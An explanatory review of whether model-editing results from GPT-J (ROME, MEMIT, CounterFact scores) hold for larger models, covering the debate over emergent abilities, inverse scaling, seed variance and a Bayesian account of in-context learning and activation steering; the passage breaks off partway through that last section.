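# Sudden changes in prompted language model behaviour, and whether editing results from small models hold for larger ones

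## The question and the background it needs

Model editing techniques change what a trained language model states about a chosen fact without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed many of these techniques on models that are small by 2026 standards, especially GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It is still uncertain whether their findings hold for much larger models.

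In a well-known example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, 2022) changed one matrix of numbers inside GPT-J so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given the opening words "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by", the edited model described a train from Berlin's main station to Rome and gave the journey time. Given an opening about what stands right across from the tower, it named the Vatican and put the Colosseum a few blocks away. Neither opening looked much like the sentence that specified the edit. Would the same edit, made the same way, have the same effects in a model a hundred times larger?

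Two samples of text are weak evidence even about GPT-J. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the intervention as more finicky than it looks and lists several limitations. Its tests are mostly on the older model GPT-2, with some on GPT-J. Asking the question properly requires knowing what an edit changes and how researchers score the result.

### What a language model computes, and where an edit acts

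A model like GPT-J takes a string of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", an unedited model would probably give "Paris" a high probability and "Rome" a low one, and spread the remaining probability over thousands of other tokens. A program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a longer answer. The text supplied at the start is called the prompt.

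Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. Model size means how many there are. The documentation page for the model, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, gives the exact count as 6,053,381,344 and the number of layers as 28. Layers are processing steps that follow one another. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds two terms to it:

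h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the vector after layer l. a_l comes from the layer's attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. m_l comes from its feedforward block, which transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into next-token probabilities.

The Eiffel Tower edit acts on m_l in one layer. A feedforward block in GPT-J contains two matrices of 4,096 by 16,384 numbers, and Meng and colleagues altered one of them with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). That matrix has about 67 million entries, or roughly 1.1 per cent of the model's parameters, and the edit leaves the rest unchanged.

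Writing the new fact into the prompt can also make GPT-J place the tower in Rome, without changing any weights. A related technique, few-shot prompting, puts worked examples of a task in the prompt. After the text "Colosseum: Rome. Prado: Madrid. Louvre:", the token "Paris" becomes a likely continuation, even without an instruction to name cities. The effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt, whereas a weight edit applies to every later prompt, including those unrelated to the edited fact.

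In GPT-J, editing the weights changed fewer unrelated answers than adding text to the prompt, though one might expect the opposite. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, compared ROME, which edits weights, with IKE, which puts the new fact and some demonstrations in front of the question. They used CounterFact, a collection of false statements that Meng's group built for testing edits. Both methods produced the new answer to the edited question more than 99 per cent of the time. Answers to unrelated questions stayed the same in 93.6 per cent of cases under ROME and 35.6 per cent under IKE. Yao and colleagues suggest that the added text affects any question that follows it, even an unrelated one.

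### Three measures of an edit

That comparison used two of the three standard measures. Efficacy measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, so that "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" now leads to "Rome". Generalisation measures whether the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, for example as "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to". Specificity measures whether answers about other subjects stay the same, so that the model still places the Louvre in Paris.

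Meng and colleagues score these by comparing the probabilities of the new answer, o*, and the old one, o^c. An edit passes on efficacy if P(o*) > P(o^c) after the edit prompt, and on generalisation if the same inequality holds after a reworded prompt. For specificity, they take nearby subjects for which the old answer is true and require P(o^c) > P(o*). Each score is the percentage of cases that pass. Their results for GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact records show why one measure is not enough.

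| State of GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Finetuned on the new statement | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Finetuned, with a limit on how far weights move | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Edited with ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Finetuning, which is ordinary further training, gets a perfect efficacy score but is close to useless, because the model then rates the new answer as more likely for almost every neighbouring subject. With the limit in place, the answers for neighbouring subjects recover, but the edit fails on rewordings. ROME does well on all three measures, though its specificity should be compared with the unedited model's 83.0, since that model already gets some of these facts wrong. Meng and colleagues combine the three scores by their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down. The combined score is 25.5 for plain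 finetuning and 91.5 for ROME.

Other papers use different names for these measures and, less obviously, different tests. Yao and colleagues call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". Their reliability test requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, and their locality test requires the model's answer about an unrelated subject to stay the same after the edit, whether or not it was correct. Suppose an edit leaves "Rome" at a probability of 0.04, "Paris" at 0.03 and a third token at 0.20. The edit passes the first test of efficacy because "Rome" is more probable than "Paris", but it fails the reliability test because the third token is the top prediction.

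The choice of test can affect an editing result more than the choice of method. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed 2,000 facts in GPT-J with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, and scored the same edits in two ways. Generalisation was 91.8 per cent on the traditional measure, which supplies the answer and checks the probabilities that the model assigns to it. It was 61.9 per cent when the model had to generate the answer freely and match it token for token. A difference between a small model in one paper and a large model in another may therefore reflect different tests rather than model size.

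### GPT-J and the frontier of late 2026

Editing a model requires access to its weights, which largely explains GPT-J's place in editing research. EleutherAI published the weights under a permissive licence. InfoQ (2021) reported that GPT-J performed comparably to the similarly sized model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and quoted the developer Aran Komatsuzaki's claim that no publicly available model of its kind did better across various tasks without examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as GPT-J, but OpenAI did not release its weights.

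Among open models, though, GPT-J was near the top in size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* described EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, released in early 2022, as the largest dense model with public weights that its developers knew of (in a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token). GPT-J, with six billion parameters, was about a third of that size. Yao and colleagues observed that earlier editing studies had typically used models of under a billion parameters, and they chose GPT-J, which now represents small-scale research, because it was larger. They had the resources to test only three of their methods on models of 13 and 20 billion parameters.

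It has remained there partly because new methods need to be tested on the same models as old ones to allow comparison. In a paper for a leading machine learning conference in 2026, Liu and colleagues still report results on GPT-J and the even smaller GPT-2 XL, and describe this as the prevailing practice. However, they treat GPT-J as secondary to their main model, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they consider closer to current models.

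GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct differ in more than size. EleutherAI cautions that GPT-J has not been finetuned to follow instructions and will not respond to a prompt as a chatbot would, whereas Llama 3 8B Instruct has had such training. With MEMIT and the same 2,000 CounterFact edits, generalisation under free generation was 61.9 per cent in GPT-J and 48.0 per cent in Llama 3. Llama 3's two billion extra parameters are unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Differences in training data, instruction tuning, architecture and the settings of the editing method could all contribute. Each of these will also differ in any comparison between GPT-J and a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date).

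At the end of 2026, the developers of the strongest models do not disclose parameter counts, so "frontier scale" does not correspond to a known size. They also keep the weights closed, so outside researchers can prompt these models but cannot edit them. Open-weight models have reached about a trillion parameters. Models of that size are generally mixture-of-experts models, which split the feedforward part of a layer into many separate blocks and send each token through only a few of them.

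"A hundred times larger" can then refer to total parameters or to the parameters active for each token. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, is about 165 times the size of GPT-J by total parameters and five times by active parameters. "Made the same way" is also ambiguous, because ROME changes a single feedforward matrix in GPT-J, and that matrix has no exact counterpart in a layer with many feedforward blocks.

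### The doubt, and three kinds of sudden change

Researchers learned much of what they know about editing facts from experiments on GPT-J and models of similar size. Larger models have responded to prompts in ways that were not apparent in smaller ones, so an edit that passes every test in GPT-J might behave differently in a much larger model, and the GPT-J tests might not predict the difference.

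The term "phase change" comes from physics and here means a large change in behaviour over a small range of some quantity. That quantity may be model size, prompt content or the number of edits, and writers do not always specify which.

When model size varies, a researcher gives the same prompts to a series of models and finds that all the smaller ones fail a task that the next one up can perform. Many researchers call such abilities emergent. When prompt content varies, the researcher uses one model with fixed weights, and the answers shift abruptly after the researcher adds worked examples or rewrites a sentence. When the number of edits varies, the researcher keeps the test prompts constant and edits the weights one fact at a time until the model stops giving sensible answers.

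Only the first of these requires a larger model. GPT-J can exhibit the other two, and there is evidence that it breaks down as edits accumulate. Researchers usually test each edit separately, undoing it before making the next. When Yao and colleagues let the edits build up instead, ROME still performed well after ten edits but had degraded by a hundred. MEMIT declined less steeply, and only after a hundred. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods collapse after a few hundred successive edits under realistic conditions. It is harder to judge how sudden these declines are, because ROME's performance could have dropped sharply or gradually between ten edits and a hundred.

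## Sudden gains in prompted ability as models grow

A larger language model usually predicts text better than a smaller one, and researchers can forecast by how much. They train a few small models, measure the loss of each (the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability), fit a curve to the results and extend it to estimate the loss of a model many times larger. Forecasting how the larger model will respond to prompts is harder.

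Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of reported emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". For few-shot prompting, this means that scores stay at chance up to some scale and rise well above chance beyond it. No one could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the small models' scores alone. Wei and colleagues also call the change a phase transition, but a gradual rise between two widely spaced models would still meet their definition, which requires only that the ability be absent at one size and present at another.

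### Where scores left chance

Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In most of the model families they cover, compute rises roughly in proportion to model size. The entries below come from their list of abilities, which gives both figures.

| Task or method | Model | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
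| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

On an arithmetic test that included two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, scores on the same test rose only at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

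The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 had the wrong architecture or training objective for the task, and they suggested training a different kind of model at a similar size. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute. PaLM scored above chance, so a different kind of model was not needed to do better than guessing.

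GPT-J would fall below the scale given in every row of the table. But the full list includes a six-billion-parameter EleutherAI model, at 1.4 × 10^22 operations, because one prompting technique began to help at that scale.

The threshold for a task can differ between model families. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. "Smaller models" in the definition therefore has to mean the smaller models that people had trained by 2022. None of these scores is a guide to what a model of a given size can do in 2026.

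### Prompting methods that help only above some size

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it gives no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known case. The worked examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps of a solution, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. On maths word problems, LaMDA models did better with this method than with ordinary few-shot prompting only when they were trained with about 10^23 operations or more. A researcher who tried it only on an eight-billion-parameter model would have had good reason to drop it.

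Another case is a model's ability to tell which of its answers are right. One method has the model propose an answer and then judge it true or false. The more common method infers the model's confidence from the probability it gives an answer relative to the other options. In a series of Anthropic models, the true-or-false method worked better only for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

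Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to show the same pattern, lowering performance in models of eight billion parameters or fewer and raising it at around 100 billion. But another group soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. So when a method fails in a small model, the cause may be the model's architecture or training as well as its size.

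### Following the examples or falling back on associations

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt can help a model in two ways. Suppose the prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The model can learn from the examples which kind of review goes with which label, or it can recognise the task and answer from associations it acquired in training. In the second case, the pairing of reviews with labels hardly matters. Both strategies give the same answers when the labels are correct, so an ordinary test doesn't show which one the model is using.

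Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models follow the examples in a prompt or rely on prior associations by reversing the examples' labels. In their prompts, enthusiastic reviews were labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50 per cent on a two-way task, and one that relies on prior associations should score above it. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and they averaged the scores over six two-way tasks with 100 test items each.

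As the share of reversed labels in the examples rose, the scores of small models stayed fairly flat, often above 50 per cent even with every label reversed. The scores of large models fell far below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. If it had followed the reversed labels on every item and otherwise made the same mistakes as before, it would have scored 9.7 per cent, so it followed them most of the time but not always.

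In a companion experiment, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could succeed only by learning from the prompt how inputs and labels were paired. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. On a hate-speech dataset, PaLM's rise came at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Several easier tasks, including classifying film reviews, showed no such threshold, and even small models beat chance on them with few examples.

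Unlike the arithmetic cases, these results concern how a model uses a prompt as well as how well it scores. Two models could be equally accurate on ordinary film reviews even if only one used the examples in the prompt. The difference would show only when a prompt contradicted something both had learned in training. An edited fact can also contradict what a model learned in training, although the implications for editing are a separate question.

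It is less certain how much of the difference model size explains. With reversed labels, the accuracy of every GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell to about 50 per cent but no lower. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore class them all as "small", so their size categories depend partly on the behaviour they want to explain. OpenAI has not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 and its relatives, so the researchers had to assume their order by size. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three versions share their training data and procedure. Its accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent with reversed labels.

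Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also changes this behaviour. No model in the Flan-PaLM family, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored below chance, even with every label reversed. Instruction tuning did help with unrelated labels, however. The eight-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 percentage points above the plain model of the same size and almost as high as the 62-billion-parameter one. Since developers now give nearly all models some training of this kind before release, a plain pretrained model is a doubtful guide to how released models behave.

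The claim that small models ignore reversed labels may also be too strong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports similar tests on two open model families, LLaMa and Falcon, averaged over 100 runs. When a model could do the task with correct labels, reversing them usually lowered both its accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer significantly. A model's score can therefore drop well before most of its answers match the reversed labels.

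### When larger models first do worse

Scores can also fall as models grow. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeQA, a test of two-choice questions that contain a negation. One question is what pushing on a pedal *isn't* an example of, with the options "speed" and "force". The correct answer is "speed", but a model that overlooks the negation will choose "force", and will do so more reliably the better it is at answering the same question without the negation.

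Zhang and colleagues gave the test to four model families with three kinds of prompt. With the bare question, accuracy fell as models grew in three of the four families, a pattern known as inverse scaling. With worked examples that included reasoning steps, accuracy rose with size in every family. GPT-3's accuracy fell with size on the bare question, fell and then rose (U-shaped scaling) when the prompt included a hint, and rose throughout with the worked examples.

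They explain this by splitting the task into answering the original question and noticing the negation. Accuracy on the original questions rose more or less steadily with size. The ability to distinguish a question from its negation stayed low and then climbed steeply, in an S-shaped curve. A simplified formula reproduces the combination. Let q be the model's accuracy on the original questions and u the share of negated questions on which it takes the negation into account. Then

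NeQA accuracy = u·q + (1 − u)(1 − q)

With made-up values for four models of increasing size, it gives a U:

| Hypothetical model | q | u | NeQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Largest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A researcher who had only the two smallest models would conclude that scale makes the problem worse. Something similar happened with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Zhang and colleagues report that four tasks, including NeQA, showed this pattern in the first round, and that later work with still larger models found performance improving again on some of them.

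GPT-3 models began to respond to the negation at a much smaller size when given a stronger prompt, and also when they had the additional training used in OpenAI's later GPT-3 series. The size at which the ability appears therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a small model that seems to lack the ability may fail only with the prompt that was tested.

Each result is based on only 100 questions, so the standard error is around five percentage points near chance. Zhang and colleagues also drew those questions from a subset on which larger models clearly did better at the non-negated version, to make the trends easier to see. That selection suits investigating the mechanism, but it probably exaggerates how common the pattern is.

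### The objection that the measure creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a different account of the jumps. They accept that larger models score better, but argue that the improvement usually appears sharp and unpredictable because of the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer that scores zero if any token is wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

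| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer entirely correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Between the first row and the second, accuracy per token rises by less than a third, while the all-or-nothing score rises about twelvefold. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, in proportion to the error rate. If the all-or-nothing score were plotted against model size, an ability might seem to appear suddenly, but it would not if the average number of wrong tokens in the same outputs were plotted instead.

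Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the smooth curves for loss. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of a correct token is then exp(−loss(N)), and the chance of getting all K tokens of an answer right is roughly that probability to the power K. The larger K is, the longer the score stays near zero and the more abruptly it seems to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but say the approximation matches the shape of the published curves.

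Small test sets make the effect worse. At an accuracy of 0.5 per token, a model would get about one ten-token answer in a thousand entirely right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score exactly zero about nine times in ten and appear to lack the ability.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains come from the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, as others had reported. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to reach the correct answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on accuracy.

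Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they called the scoring method at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string.

However, multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a continuous score shifts smoothly with scale but a benchmark reports only how often the score exceeds a cutoff. The reported number can then change sharply. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.28 and a wrong option 0.30, and the next model gives them 0.31 and 0.29. The first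 model gets no credit and the second gets full credit. If many questions are close to this boundary at the same time, the total score jumps.

BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the published cases, provides similar evidence. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, had annotated its emergent abilities by hand, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of them appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps with the Brier score, which penalises a model by the squared distance between its probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image-reconstruction networks. These networks improved smoothly with size, but an "ability" appeared suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen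 cutoff.

A few cases may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families, which gives nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for a jump.

This objection applies only partly to the flipped-label results. Accuracy on a two-way task has the same threshold, so a gradual shift of probability from the familiar label to the one in the prompt could produce an abrupt switch in answers. But the switch is real, because a model that scores 22.5 per cent gives the opposite of its former answer on most items, whether the change with scale was gradual or sudden.

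Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, but they explicitly do not rule out real ones in large models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions how reassuring even this limited claim is. Users often care about the all-or-nothing result, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all. Researchers may also identify the smooth measure only after seeing the jump, and it is not clear that they can predict the all-or-nothing result from it. That prediction is easy in the ten-token example, where the length is known and the errors are assumed to be independent, but neither condition holds for writing software. The mirage objection explains many jumps well, but it does not show that anyone could have forecast them.

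### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, report cases where jumps remain under a continuous measure. This suggests that the choice of measure does not create every jump.

Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, saved copies along the way and tested each copy on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved smoothly from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam test), and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold was about the same for all four tasks and all three model sizes.

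Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two exam tests with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but they explain that this can mislead. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without getting any better at identifying the correct answer. Before the threshold, the models in this experiment did no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve, such as the one for LaMDA, needs to be compared with the score for an even spread before it counts as gradual progress on the task.

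Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. With η as the threshold and L as the loss, normalised performance is zero while L ≥ η and some function f(L) once L < η. When the amount of training text is fixed, the loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N0 and α are positive constants. The threshold in loss then corresponds to a threshold in size, N = N0·(η − L∞)^(−1/α), which is what Wei and colleagues would have observed. Change the amount of text and the size threshold moves, while the loss threshold stays where it was.

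Du and colleagues trained six-billion-parameter models, the same size as GPT-J, on different amounts of data. Those trained on up to 500 billion tokens stayed near chance on all four tasks, while the one trained on three trillion tokens passed the threshold.

The result gives only limited support to the idea of sudden change. Once the loss is below the threshold, performance climbs gradually, so the curve bends at the threshold but does not jump. Loss values also depend on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so the 2.2 threshold does not apply to another developer's model. Du and colleagues also caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

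Opposite trends within one test can also produce a flat stretch followed by a rise. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions of six multiple-choice tasks by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. The average barely changes while the two groups move in opposite directions, then rises sharply when both begin to improve. On this account the rise is real, but looking at the groups separately makes it easier to explain and predict. The evidence covers only these six tasks, and the paper expresses doubt that all emergent tasks follow the pattern.

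### Differences between training runs of one size

A weakness of nearly all the evidence so far is that each point on a scaling chart usually represents a single training run, because large models are expensive to train. The random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so a different seed gives a different model of the same size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and others had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome, which a single run will usually show, switched abruptly from failure to success.

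Suppose the probability of learning a task is 0.1 in a small model, 0.4 in a medium one and 0.8 in a large one. A researcher who trains one of each will see only the large model succeed 43 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8), and will report that the ability emerges at the largest size, even though average performance over many training runs would rise steadily with size.

The clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. They therefore disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues, and hold that an individual model either has or has not learned the skill, however one measures it. They also disagree with the usual reading of Wei and colleagues, and argue that the size at which a jump appears need not be the size at which the skill becomes learnable. In the addition task, success suddenly became possible at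 three layers, where some runs succeeded, but most runs did not succeed until the model was well past that size.

To use less compute than training language models from scratch, the researchers started with two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the smaller model's scores split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25 per cent, the score for guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around or above 25 per cent. The loss also split, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

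The models that scored near zero on the four-option test did far worse than guessing because they failed to answer in the required format. The runs differed largely in whether the model had learned to answer with a letter, which is a narrower skill than knowing the material. Resetting two layers of a finished model also produces less variety than training from scratch would, or at least a different kind. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, so it is unknown whether such clusters occur at that scale.

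### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently moved from comparing finished models of different sizes to tracking models during training, to look for an internal change that coincides with the new behaviour. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump happened at a different time for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models. It never happened in some of the smallest models, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

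The leap is in a probability, so the choice of an all-or-nothing measure cannot explain it. Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens contribute to the next prediction. When the leap occurred, several heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the preceding token or on the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the copy after the leap on the copy before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, and interprets this as a sign of real reorganisation.

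These experiments are better evidence of sudden learning than anything from 2022, but they support a narrower claim. They used simple tasks and models far smaller than GPT-J, and the sudden change occurred over the course of a single training run. If an ability appears abruptly in every run but sooner in larger models, its curve across model sizes can still be either smooth or jagged, depending on when training stops.

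Reference works from 2026 still treat the question as unsettled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting phenomena in the field, then notes that their suddenness is disputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, is more definite about the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues. It attributes some reported cases to the choice of measure but not others, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations.

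*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of measure, separate analysis of easy and hard questions, a change of prompt and an examination of the mechanism. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic does not survive a change of measure. NeQA's transition still occurs when the prompt changes, but at a different model size. The sudden gain on MMLU has held up under continuous measures in two sets of experiments, but in one of them part of what the models learned was the answer format. The mechanism is best supported for the copying task in Pythia, in models with at most 410 million parameters. Such evidence is mostly missing for the large models that prompted the debate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as an open problem how to determine which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

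## Sudden changes within one model as the prompt changes

A model's behaviour can also change abruptly when only its prompt changes. If the prompt includes a few worked examples of an unusual kind of answer, the model may still answer as before, but with several dozen more examples it may give the unusual kind of answer almost every time.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for when such switches occur. They describe the model's answers with Bayes' rule, treating each example in the prompt as evidence about which of two ways of answering applies. They call the result the model's "belief", though they measure the probability the model gives to an answer.

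### A prior plus accumulated evidence

Let c stand for the unusual way of answering, c′ for any other way, and x for the prompt. Bayes' rule, written in logarithms, gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left-hand side is the log odds of the unusual behaviour, which are zero when both ways of answering are equally likely and negative when the unusual one is less likely. The right-hand side is the prior (the log odds before the prompt gives any examples) followed by the evidence from the examples.

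Suppose that all N examples in the prompt agree with c. Language models seem to gain less from later examples than from earlier ones, so the evidence would grow more slowly than N. Other researchers had found that a model's loss on the nth example falls towards a floor roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Summing these terms over all N examples gives about A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues use this as the evidence term and write γ for A/(1 − α).

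Their formula also covers activation steering, a technique that adds a vector to a model's internal state while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. To make the vector, they average the internal state over inputs that show the behaviour and subtract the average over contrasting inputs. If the model represents the behaviour as a direction in its internal state, a push of strength m along that direction should change the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

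log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior and a is the effect of one unit of steering. A sigmoid function turns the log odds into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The unusual answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples at which that happens:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented example of the formula without steering, the prior is −6 and the evidence equals the square root of N (so γ = 1 and α = 1/2).

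| Examples in the prompt | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the unusual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |

Adding 2 to the prior moves the midpoint from 36 examples to 16, whether the increase comes from steering or from starting with a model more inclined to the behaviour.

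The log odds in this case rise smoothly, and they rise fastest at the start, when the answers hardly change. The first example adds 1.0 to the log odds but less than half a percentage point to the probability, while the 37th adds only 0.08 to the log odds but about two percentage points to the probability. The change looks even sharper if a program always picks the more probable answer. It picks the familiar answer with 35 examples and the unusual one with 37, so a smooth rise in the log odds can produce an abrupt change in output.

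### How well the formula fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of 1,000 questions. Each set concerns a persona that the model does not normally adopt, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Every question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model cannot match the persona just by always answering "yes". Each prompt contained 0 to 128 examples of the persona's answers, followed by a new question.

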